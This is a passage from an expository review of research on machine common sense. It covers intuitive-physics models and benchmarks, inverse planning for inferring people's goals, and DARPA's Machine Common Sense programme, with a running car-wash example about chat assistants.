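Many networks make a single prediction and assign no probabilities. For these, researchers measure surprise as prediction error, the distance between what the network predicted and what happened. Squared error ranks events in the same order as −log p if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, but otherwise the rankings can differ. Prediction error also rises when a scene is merely busy or fast, so the results depend heavily on the choice of videos.

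The usual safeguard is a set of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is impossible if the brick is there and expected if it isn't, so neither the brick nor the ball's motion alone is enough to identify the impossible videos. The paired questions in CORE-100 follow the same principle.

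Even careful matching leaves some doubt about what the score measures. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues that a score for the whole video can't show whether the surprise came from the violation or from something else in the scene. It addresses this by marking where and when the violation is visible and measuring the prediction error there. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adds that a good score may partly reflect a model's general ability to follow how images change over time.

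### How much to build in

Designers disagree about how much a system should know about objects before it sees any video. ADEPT, PLATO and V-JEPA represent three answers.

| | ADEPT | PLATO | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating a scene into objects | Learned, but with a fixed choice of rough shapes | Supplied with the videos | No explicit objects |
| Following an object over time | Built in | Supplied with the videos | No explicit tracking |
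| How objects move and interact | Built-in physics engine | Learned | Learned |
| Training videos | 1,000 simulated clips | 300,000 simulated clips | Years of natural video |

ADEPT is closest to the intuitive physics engine. In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find the objects in each frame and reduce them to rough shapes, using a thin slab for a screen and an ellipsoid for nearly everything else. A physics engine then predicts how the shapes will move. The program keeps many guesses about the scene, compares each with the next frame and gives more weight to those that match. This technique, called particle filtering, lets it track an object behind a screen.

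An ordinary physics engine would give almost no probability to an object vanishing, so if one did vanish, every guess would fail at once. Smith, Mei and colleagues therefore gave objects a very low probability of appearing, disappearing or changing speed for no reason. When an object vanishes, ADEPT registers high surprise and can keep tracking the rest of the scene.

The researchers tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos of objects that had not appeared in training, covering eight kinds of scene modelled largely on infant experiments. ADEPT ranked 79% of the pairs correctly, while the best of three networks without built-in objects ranked 63% correctly. Only ADEPT beat chance on all eight kinds of scene. Sixty people rated a sample of the videos, and ADEPT came close to their performance on six of the eight kinds.

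ADEPT can register little surprise when an object passes through a wall. Its physics engine correctly predicts that the wall will stop the object, and ADEPT correctly locates the object on the far side. The failure comes from a small design choice to measure the distance between the predicted and observed positions in a straight line, ignoring the wall between them. When that distance is short, ADEPT treats the mismatch as a slight error of vision.

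Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, built PLATO, a network that predicts how objects behave without using a physics engine. They gave it each object's outline and labelled which outlines in successive frames belonged to the same object. PLATO learns to compress each object into a code of 16 numbers and to predict each object's next code from its history and the other objects. The test covered five concepts, including that objects persist when hidden and that solid objects don't pass through each other. The researchers made the physically impossible test videos by splicing possible ones so that every pair of neighbouring frames was possible. A network could therefore detect the violation only by retaining information from earlier frames.

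PLATO was right 73% of the time, averaged over the five concepts. A comparison network that compressed the whole scene into a single code was right 58% of the time, even though it had about four million more adjustable values. It did no better than chance on three of the concepts. This is good evidence for representing objects separately, because the two networks were otherwise closely matched. But in earlier trials, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap when the training videos resembled the test videos. Object representations may therefore matter most in situations that the training data doesn't cover, which is where long-tail failures occur.

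Piloto and colleagues also report that PLATO needs only 50,000 clips, which they equate to 28 hours of visual experience, to show clear effects. This conflicts with their estimate of 52 days for all 300,000 clips, by which 50,000 clips would be nearly nine days. They caution that neither PLATO's experience nor its simulated scenes can be compared directly with an infant's.

Meta's V-JEPA has no built-in representation of objects. Its encoder turns video into an internal code, and its predictor fills in the code for parts of the video hidden during training. Predicting a code instead of individual pixels lets the network discard details that don't help it predict. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used the prediction error of a V-JEPA model trained only on natural videos to pick out the impossible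 videos in three sets of staged scenes. The model was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. On a held-out part of IntPhys, it did at least as well as human participants on every property tested.

A network that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks on the three sets, and neither did Qwen2-VL-7B or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that also accept video. Garrido and colleagues used the video length that gave each model its best score, so all these figures are closer to upper limits than to typical performance.

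### Whether core knowledge must be built in

Core knowledge is the theory that infants have separate systems for reasoning about objects, agents, places, number, forms and social beings. Some of its supporters think these systems are innate. Smith, Mei and colleagues followed the theory and built object representations into ADEPT. Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA that machines don't need such knowledge built in.

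V-JEPA learned from ordinary video that objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. This refutes the strongest engineering version of the claim, that a network can't learn any such expectations this way. Even a relatively small version, with 115 million parameters, scored over 85% on IntPhys. Another version scored over 70% on each property after training on only 128 hours of unique video, though it went through that video about 2,000 times.

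The evidence doesn't cover all of core knowledge, even about objects. V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. Solidity is one of the most basic expectations in core knowledge theory. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos may show too few interactions between objects, that the network may receive too few frames per second, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. They have not tested which explanation is right.

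The result is even weaker evidence about infants, because a machine that learns object permanence from years of video shows only that it can be learned, not that infants learn it that way. V-JEPA also depends on design choices. Predicting a code instead of pixels seems to matter a great deal, but the two networks also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that choice. The choice of training videos matters too, since a version trained only on short clips of hand movements and simple actions scored close to chance.

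### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA had scored close to the maximum on the original IntPhys, so a Meta team built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The team made 1,416 videos in a modern game engine, with realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. All the videos test whether a model keeps track of objects that are out of view. They cover permanence, unchanging shape, continuous movement and solidity.

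The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50%. The "hidden answers" column covers videos whose answers the team did not release.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
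| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Testers could thus infer almost nothing from V-JEPA's near-perfect score on simple scenes about how it would do on realistic ones. The comparison with people on the main set even gives the models an advantage, since Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. People had some help too, as they first watched ten videos of possible events, and their score is based on the majority vote of three raters.

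Poor memory may explain some of the failures. The videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier tests did, while V-JEPA typically handles three or four seconds at a time. A model that loses track of a hidden ball may still have learned that balls don't vanish. But a robot or car relying on that model would still act as if the ball were gone.

These 2025 scores don't cover newer models. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that predicts what will happen in three simple simulated environments. The network's prediction error rose consistently when an object jumped to a random place. This test is much simpler than IntPhys 2, so the result doesn't show that the gap has closed.

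### From staged scenes to a kitchen or a street

Hand-built engines work only for the materials and events their designers have modelled. The engine Battaglia and colleagues used handles rigid objects, so it could simulate a falling plate but not the soup on it. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* uses a different kind of simulator for liquids, and suggests that similar methods could handle sand or mashed potato. Each new material, such as the cloth of a tea towel or the plastic of a bag, takes more engineering, and so does deciding which simulator applies when an egg breaks.

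A simulator also needs an accurate description of the scene. Battaglia and colleagues started from the blocks' true positions and added noise, so their program never had to find the blocks in a picture. PLATO received ready-made object outlines. A household robot would have to find the objects itself and estimate properties that a camera can't measure directly, such as how heavy a closed box is or how slippery a wet plate is.

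Networks such as V-JEPA avoid some of this work by learning from video, but the tests they pass differ from what a product has to do. A tester can compare two nearly identical videos and ask which is more surprising. A car has only one video stream and no matched copy, so its developers would have to choose how much surprise should trigger a warning. Too low a threshold would cause false alarms over things like flapping plastic bags, and too high a threshold would miss real problems.

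Physically impossible events don't happen on a street, so high surprise there means that the model's prediction was wrong, and by then it may be too late to brake. The developer needs to know whether the model can predict ordinary dangers in time, such as a ball rolling out from behind a parked van, and whether it can predict how its own actions would change the outcome. The V-JEPA model that Garrido and colleagues tested predicts only as an observer, without taking planned actions into account. A driving simulator can test both kinds of prediction more directly than measuring surprise can.

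Even a crude simulator could answer the car-wash question if someone put the car in it and checked where the car ended up, and neither step depends on physics. Some researchers have language models write such simulations on demand, but a model that fails to account for the car when it answers could also leave it out of the simulation.

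## Modelling how people infer what others want

A simulator can show that a parked car stays where it is, but whether that matters depends on what the person asking wants. People routinely infer one another's goals, usually from very little evidence. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others want, believe and intend "theory of mind". One account of this ability is precise enough to run as a computer program.

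### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people make sense of an action by asking which goal would make it a sensible thing to do. Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

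P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the observer saw any actions, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to take those actions. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To fill in P(actions | goal), the observer needs a theory of how people choose. Baker and colleagues assumed that people usually pick the best action available but sometimes don't. If U(a, g) is the utility of action a for someone with goal g, meaning the reward it brings minus what it costs, then

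P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × U(a, g))

The number β sets how reliably people choose the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best one.

Researchers had long proposed that people expect others to maximize rewards and minimize costs. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children reason about beliefs and desires in this way by age five, but it was still unclear whether infants start with the same assumption.

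### Two reasons to go to the car wash

Suppose someone is going to the car wash either to get a clean car or to buy a gift card. Achieving the goal is worth 10, walking 50 metres costs 1, and getting the car out and parking it again costs 2. These numbers are invented for illustration. They give the following utilities:

| Goal | Walk | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| A clean car | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
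| A gift card | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Walking brings no reward to someone who wants a clean car, because the car stays at home. A shorter distance reduces the effort of walking but doesn't change the reward. If the person wants a gift card instead, walking achieves the same result as driving with less effort. A planner that always picks the option with the higher value, measured as reward minus effort, would have a perfect selectivity score on this pair of questions.

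An observer can use the same table to infer a person's goal from their action. Suppose a neighbour drives to the car wash and β is 1. Someone who wanted a clean car would almost certainly drive, while someone who wanted a gift card would drive about 27% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the neighbour wants a clean car is now 1/(1 + 0.27) ≈ 0.79. If the neighbour walks instead, that chance falls below one in a thousand.

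An adviser who isn't sure of the goal can weigh the two rows of the table by their probabilities. If p is the chance that the asker wants a clean car, then

- the expected value of walking is p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 10p
- the expected value of driving is 8

Walking is the better advice only if p is below 0.1. With these numbers, even a one-in-five chance that the asker wants a clean car is enough to justify recommending driving, because a wasted trip is worse than an unnecessary drive.

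In the viral question, the asker says they want to wash the car, so the goal is easy to infer. The answer depends on the zero in the top row. An inverse planner, like a simulator, gets this right only if its model already includes the car. If it treated reaching the car wash as achieving the goal, it would give walking a 9 and recommend it.

### How well inverse planning fits people's judgements

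Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The best-fitting version of the model assumed that the dot mostly keeps its goal but occasionally changes it, and its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97. A version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82, because it had to treat every change of direction as a mistake.

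However, a rule of thumb that used only the dot's latest move correlated at 0.96 with people's ratings. In most of the animations, the latest move already pointed to the right goal. The two approaches gave different predictions mainly when the maze had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall and its latest move fitted A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The inverse-planning model did the same, while the rule of thumb gave the two goals almost equal ratings.

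The evidence that people infer goals by reversing the planning process, rather than just following a cue, therefore comes from a small share of the trials. In a second experiment, where people judged the dot's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, the best model's lead was only slightly larger (0.95 against 0.91). The near tie matters for engineers testing such systems, because a simple cue can match the full model on ordinary cases and fail when the answer depends on something the person could have done but didn't.

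*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method from places in a maze to social goals, modelling how people infer whether one character is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. Later models also infer beliefs, by assuming that a person sees only part of the situation and acts on what they have seen. Inferring beliefs helps explain, for example, why someone is searching an empty drawer.

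### Infants and neural networks on the same tests

If inverse planning describes an early human ability, even infants should expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks that both infants and programs can take. In each task, a simple shape behaves consistently in eight short videos and then does something either expected or unexpected. In 288 sessions over Zoom, the researchers showed the videos to 58 infants aged 11 months and measured how long they looked.

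| Task | Unexpected event | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal objects | Two objects swap places and the shape goes to the one it used to ignore | Yes |
| Several agents | The familiar shape, not a newcomer, changes its preferred object | No |
| Blocked goal | The shape changes its preferred object although it could still reach the old one | No |
| Efficient agent | The shape repeats an old detour after the obstacle has gone | Yes |
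| Inefficient agent | A shape that always made needless detours goes on making them | No clear difference |
| Tool use | The shape fetches a key that it no longer needs | No |

The infants thus expected the shape to go for an object rather than a place, and to take an efficient route. Their failures are harder to interpret. In the task with several agents, for example, the newcomer appeared only in the expected video and may have attracted attention just because it was new.

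Stojnić and colleagues compared the infants with three neural networks trained on thousands of similar videos, two to predict the shape's next move and one to predict the next video frame. All three predicted that a shape that had taken efficient routes before would do so again, even more strongly than the infants did. None predicted that the shape would follow its preferred object to a new place. One network predicted that it would return to the old place, and the other two networks' predictions favoured neither place.

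The networks seemed to do better than the infants on tool use, but they used a shortcut. Their surprise scores were higher for the needless trip to the key when the barrier that the key opened had disappeared, but not when the barrier was still there and no longer in the way.

Overall, a dummy model that was equally surprised by everything matched the infants' pattern of surprise more closely than the networks did. Its error was 0.14, while theirs were between 0.30 and 0.49. This comparison makes the networks look worse than they are, because the infants showed no clear difference in surprise on four of the six tasks, and the dummy model never shows one. The task with the swapped objects is better evidence that the networks lacked something infants have.

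### A planner against a network

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark study didn't include an inverse planner, partly because raw video doesn't identify the agents and objects, which a planner needs to know. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) included one in their comparison on *AGENT*, a different benchmark that supplies this information. AGENT has 8,400 3D animations based on infant experiments. In one scenario, a shape jumps while partly hidden by a screen. The screen then drops, revealing either a wall that explains the jump or no reason for it.

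The planner combines inverse planning with a physics engine. It estimates how much the shape values each object and how much effort each movement takes, then computes the path the shape would take given those estimates. Its surprise is the distance between that path and the one in the video. The competing model is a neural network that summarizes the shape's earlier behaviour as a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the path directly.

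The table gives the share of pairs in which each program registered more surprise at the surprising video, where chance is 0.5.

| Training | Planner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| On every kind of test | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| With one type of test left out | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| With one whole scenario left out | 0.94 | 0.71 |

A single human observer scored 0.91, so the network seemed to perform almost as well as a person as long as it had trained on the same kinds of test. Shu and colleagues found that it had partly learned to exploit regularities in the videos. In two types of test, for example, the shape always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the path without inferring what the shape preferred. When trained without the test in which a shape passes straight through a wall, the network gave that event a lower surprise score than the normal path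 in 95% of pairs.

The planner generalized better because it had much less to learn. Its designers had given it objects, physics and the idea that agents weigh rewards against effort, and the benchmark's scenarios rest on the same idea. Both programs also received the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene. The result is good evidence that these built-in assumptions help when they are correct and the input is clean, but it doesn't show how often they would be correct in a kitchen. Even in AGENT, the planner did worst when it overestimated the effort of jumping and predicted that a shape would walk around a low wall.

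None of these networks was a large language model, and they learned mostly from the benchmarks' own videos, so their failures are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

### Helping someone who gives vague instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words, then uses it to decide how to help. In one example, a person setting a dinner table puts out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A sensible helper would bring three of each, even though the person didn't say how many.

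CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions only a little of the rest. It works in four steps:

1. For each possible goal, a search program computes a good joint plan.
2. CLIPS checks how well the person's actions so far fit each plan.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a summary of part of that plan. CLIPS multiplies this by the result of the previous step to get the probability of each goal.
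4. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible.

The second step leaves out the assistant's own behaviour. If CLIPS treated its own actions as evidence, it might infer after standing still for a while that the person's goal needs no help. The fourth step is the same calculation as the choice between walking and driving above. When someone asks for "the red door" and there are two, CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both likely goals.

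Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS and 100 people on the same 30 puzzles. In each puzzle, someone wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors, and asks for help with a key or a door. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms of help that were chosen.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
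|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The literal assistant used a language model to interpret the instruction without considering the person's goal, then carried it out in the easiest way. If asked for one red key, it would fetch one, even if the person needed two to reach the gem. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, did hardly better than guessing among the four gems, which would give the right one a probability of 0.25. In a second set of 25 problems, in a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 using only words and 0.25 using only actions.

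These results show how much the actions and the words add to each other, because that comparison changes only one thing at a time. The comparison with GPT-4V is less fair. CLIPS had an exact map, the rules in a form it could search and a complete list of goals, while GPT-4V had written rules and a single picture, with no worked examples. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and may have been particularly weak at spatial puzzles. The time CLIPS saved also calls for caution, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured it with a simulated partner who planned the way CLIPS assumes people plan.

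CLIPS cannot ask which key the person means. Its rule for choosing actions doesn't consider the value of finding out more, so an assistant built this way would guess in cases where a person would ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this as future work, and it is a serious gap for a chat assistant, which can ask with almost no effort.

### Listing the goals by hand

The main objection to inverse planning is that someone has to write down the possible goals and costs before the program can compare them. Baker and colleagues marked three goals with letters. Shu and colleagues assumed that every goal is an object and every cost is physical effort. CLIPS checks every listed goal one by one, whether the list contains four gems or a dozen household tasks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when there are too many goals, plans and possible instructions.

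Outside a puzzle, no one supplies a list of possible goals. Someone who asks how to get to a car wash may want to apply for a job there, complain about a scratch or meet a friend. If a model's list omits a goal, that goal has zero probability, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. People's reasons for preferring one action to another are just as open-ended. Someone may prefer to drive because of a bad knee, heavy rain or an appointment in ten minutes. This is the old problem of relevance again, because the mathematics provides a way to compare explanations but not a way to find them.

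Language models are good at suggesting explanations, so several research groups now combine them with inverse planning, as in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in automating work previously done by hand. Given a story and a question, its language model picks out the events, proposes a few possible goals or beliefs, and estimates each probability needed. The system then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

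AutoToM also decides which hidden factors to include. It begins with as few as it can and scores the resulting model:

utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden factors)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the possible answers, which is zero when one answer has probability 1. The term α is a small penalty for complexity. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a factor or looks further back in the story.

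In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while her back is turned, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model considers only the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.693, and a penalty of 0.04 brings the utility to −0.733. AutoToM then adds Kavya's goal and her action, because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

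Zhang and colleagues ran AutoToM with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, on five benchmarks of questions about goals and beliefs.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short stories about false beliefs) | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM (varied everyday stories) | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA (long records of household activity) | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 63.6% | 81.4% |
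| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% |

When the researchers specified the models by hand, the average rose only to 82.7%, so automating that step lowered it by less than two points. This is a strong reply to the objection, at least for questions like these. The gains were largest where a model has to track many events or nested beliefs. They were smallest on BigToM, the benchmark closest to the short everyday questions people ask a chat assistant, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3% on its own. Newer models may have narrowed the gap on the other benchmarks too, since all of these scores come from models available by early 2025.

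AutoToM calls the language model many times for each question, and Zhang and colleagues list this computation as a problem for applications with a tight budget. They also report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations, misjudges probabilities when two explanations are similar, or overlooks a factor that matters. The scoring formula can't catch these errors because it measures certainty, not accuracy. If the language model gives a confident but bad estimate, AutoToM stops early and gives the wrong answer.

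Another approach has the language model write the whole probabilistic model. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people facing a new situation build a small mental model of just that situation, using whatever knowledge seems relevant. In their system, a language model retrieves the relevant knowledge and writes it as a short program, and a separate inference step computes the answer. On stories about sports contests, the system's judgements were closer to people's than those of the same language model answering directly or reasoning step by step. Matching people's judgements on sports stories is a narrower achievement than giving correct advice. Writing and running a new program for each question also takes more computation than answering directly.

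Neither study tested the car-wash question. To answer it, a system like AutoToM would have to prompt its language model with something like "How likely is someone who wants a clean car to leave it at home and walk to the car wash?" There is some reason to expect the model to answer this better than the original question, since Wu and colleagues found that models usually got the facts right when asked about them separately. But this wording already mentions that the car stays at home. If the prompt asked only how likely someone is to walk 50 metres to a car wash, the model could give too much weight to the short distance, as chat assistants do, and the error would carry through Bayes' rule into the system's conclusion.

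## Training machines on infant development and human judgements

The intuitive physics engine and the inverse planner each copy one human ability. In October 2018 DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme asked for something broader, a machine with the common sense of an 18-month-old child. The programme also funded a very different approach, in which a system learns everyday knowledge by reading the web and need not imitate how children think.

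### A child and a librarian

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), planned for four years of work starting in June 2019. It set out the two tracks like this:

| | Learning like a child | Reading like a librarian |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Models of how children reason about objects, places and agents | A store of everyday knowledge that answers questions about text and images |
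| Whose common sense | An 18-month-old's | An average American adult's in 2018 |
| Who builds it | AI researchers and developmental psychologists | Anyone, using any technique |
| Tests | Versions of experiments on infants | Five sets of questions from the Allen Institute for AI |

The child track follows the cognitive strategy, and the librarian track comes close to the engineering strategy. But the programme could not have shown which strategy works better, because the tracks had no tests in common.

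Librarian teams were to answer 50% of the questions correctly after one year and 80% after four. At least one of these targets was too easy. Eight days before DARPA published its call, *BERT* (2018), by Devlin and colleagues at Google, described a general-purpose language model that scored 86% on SWAG, the only one of the five question sets finished at the time.

The child track had three levels of difficulty. At the first, a model only had to predict events and show surprise when something impossible happened. At the second, it had to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place from experience. At the third, it had to solve problems. Each target was the share of developmental milestones on which a model had to match human performance.

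| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

DARPA kept Gunning's idea of a service that checks other AI systems' actions, especially in new situations. In Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*, Howard Shrobe, who later managed the programme, gave an example of what this requires. A recipe for scrambled eggs may begin with putting two eggs in a bowl, and even a bad cook knows to crack them first. Cracking the eggs is a hidden constraint, like bringing the car to the car wash. Neither DARPA's 2022 progress report nor its programme page describes a working version of the service.

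### Core knowledge

The child track took its list of abilities from core knowledge theory, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues developed. Gunning gives three of its principles for reasoning about objects:

- Cohesion: an object holds together as it moves. A cup doesn't leave its handle behind when someone lifts it.
- Continuity: an object moves along a connected path. A ball can't get from one side of a room to the other without crossing the space between.
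- Contact: an object moves only when another object touches it. A toy car doesn't set off across the floor by itself.

DARPA concentrated on three of the theory's six systems, those for objects, agents and places. Its call included a chart of what children can do at each stage from birth to 18 months, but warned that both the ages and the grouping of abilities were uncertain. The machines had to have the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end, but didn't have to acquire them in the same order as children. Teams could build knowledge in, have a system learn everything from scratch, or do something in between.

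The evaluators turned the theory into a list of more than twenty concepts. The object concepts include the ideas that solid things don't occupy the same space and that hidden things still exist. The agent concepts include the ideas that people act efficiently and know only what they have seen. The place concepts include using landmarks to find the way and avoiding dangerous spots.

DARPA also suggested that core knowledge could help with the frame problem, because it includes the expectation that objects change only if an agent acts on them. This is a useful default, but ice melts and milk goes sour even when no agent acts on them. The default does imply that the parked car in the car-wash question stays where it is unless someone moves it, but chat assistants can fail to use that fact even when they have it.

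### Testing machines as psychologists test infants

Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), members of the evaluation team, explain how they built their tests in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. They varied a few features of a scene independently to see which ones made a system fail, instead of producing one overall score.

One test checks whether a system expects a moving object to follow a continuous path. An object crosses a room, and in half the videos it briefly vanishes on the way. Moore and colleagues varied four things:

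- how the object moves: straight across, across while coming nearer or going further away, or tossed in an arc
- whether its path is possible or impossible
- whether there are two screens for it to pass behind
- whether the system met the object in training

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The team made fifty sets of videos for each test design, varying details such as wall colour so that no single detail could decide the result. If a system does poorly only on combinations with a tossed object, its developers know what to work on.

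The team also limited what systems could see before the test. Developers received a program for generating practice scenes, but it could produce only possible events and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements in the test. They could add any other training data. This setup was meant to imitate an infant's visit to a laboratory, where the infant knows a lot about objects but has never seen the particular events it is shown.

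In the possible scenes, the systems did better on average when there were no screens. They also did better with objects moving in a straight line than with tossed ones. Some systems handled new objects much better than others did, but Moore and colleagues don't identify them or explain the difference.

Their most useful finding for a product developer is that every system was more likely to call a possible scene impossible than the reverse. The same bias appeared in all their tests of object knowledge up to then. It resembles the over-activation that Li and colleagues found in language models, and it would make trouble for a service that checks other systems' actions. Suppose such a service reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unreasonable. If it catches nine of those but also rejects a tenth of the 990 reasonable ones, it raises 108 alarms, and 99 of them are false. (These numbers are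 invented.)

Copying infants also raises the question of whether a machine should resemble infants or adults. Adults are better at noticing that an object has suddenly appeared, while infants are better at noticing that one has disappeared. A machine can't match both patterns, and for most products the adult one matters more.

It is hard to say when a machine has matched infants. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, points out that infants have no 100% score for a machine to match. Psychologists compare how long a group of infants looks at two events, and conclude from a reliable difference that infants in general expect one of them. This is a different kind of result from a machine ranking 80% of video pairs correctly.

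Surprise at impossible events may also not lead to correct action. Young infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid barrier, but two-year-olds asked to find a falling object reach for the place where it would have landed without the barrier. Moore and colleagues therefore began adding tasks in which a system must move through a simulated room and fetch something. In one, it sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and must go to the correct side. A household robot needs to pass this kind of test because it has to avoid putting a cup where it will fall, not just register surprise when it does.

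### What came of the two tracks

DARPA does not appear to have published final scores against its targets, although the call required written test reports every six months. Moore billed his talk *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* as a post-mortem of the programme and promised to discuss the weaknesses it had exposed in AI, but the abstract doesn't list them. According to the summary of his interview on Human Centered's podcast *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), tools built on language models still lack a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. The summary cites no scores, but the poor results of video models on IntPhys 2, published the same year, are consistent with this claim.

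The best-documented successes are three robot experiments that DARPA (2022) announced in June of that year. All three robots learned entirely in simulation:

- At the University of California, Berkeley, a four-legged robot learned to adapt quickly to changing ground. It climbed slippery, leaf-covered steps without cameras, using only its sense of its own position and movement.
- At Oregon State University, a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to carry shifting loads, such as sloshing liquid. It walked on a treadmill for several minutes with each of four kinds of load. Before the training it had fallen immediately.
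- University of Utah researchers trained robots with multi-fingered hands to pick up unfamiliar objects. They succeeded more than 93% of the time, against 78% for existing methods, which cuts the failures from 22% to less than 7%.

These are real gains outside the training environment, which is what someone deploying a robot wants, but they provide little evidence about core knowledge. DARPA compared the robots to infants learning from experience, but the methods it describes involve practising in simulation, and it doesn't mention separate systems for reasoning about objects or agents. The Berkeley team even left out example movements and planned footsteps. An engineer with no interest in infants could have chosen the same approach. The announcement also doesn't give the number of grasping attempts, so the precision of the 93% figure is unknown.

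DARPA reported in 2022 that one technique on the librarian track learned from large collections of video to forecast people's actions up to 30 seconds ahead. Researchers were also building a large store of machine-written everyday facts, related to earlier work on COMET, a language model trained to produce such facts. Two of the track's five question sets became Physical IQA and Social IQA, which Gevers and Daelemans later found to be unreliable predictors of performance on other tasks. Even a complete set of final scores would therefore not have shown how useful the librarian was.

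The child track's tests may be its most lasting products. One of its evaluation teams created the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and the larger team put its own test scenes online for anyone to use. The funding also helped a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology begin modelling young children's abilities, according to a talk in CBMM's *Developing Intelligence Mission*.

### Disputes over what infants know

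Copying infants assumes that psychologists know what infants can do and how they come to do it. Both are in dispute.

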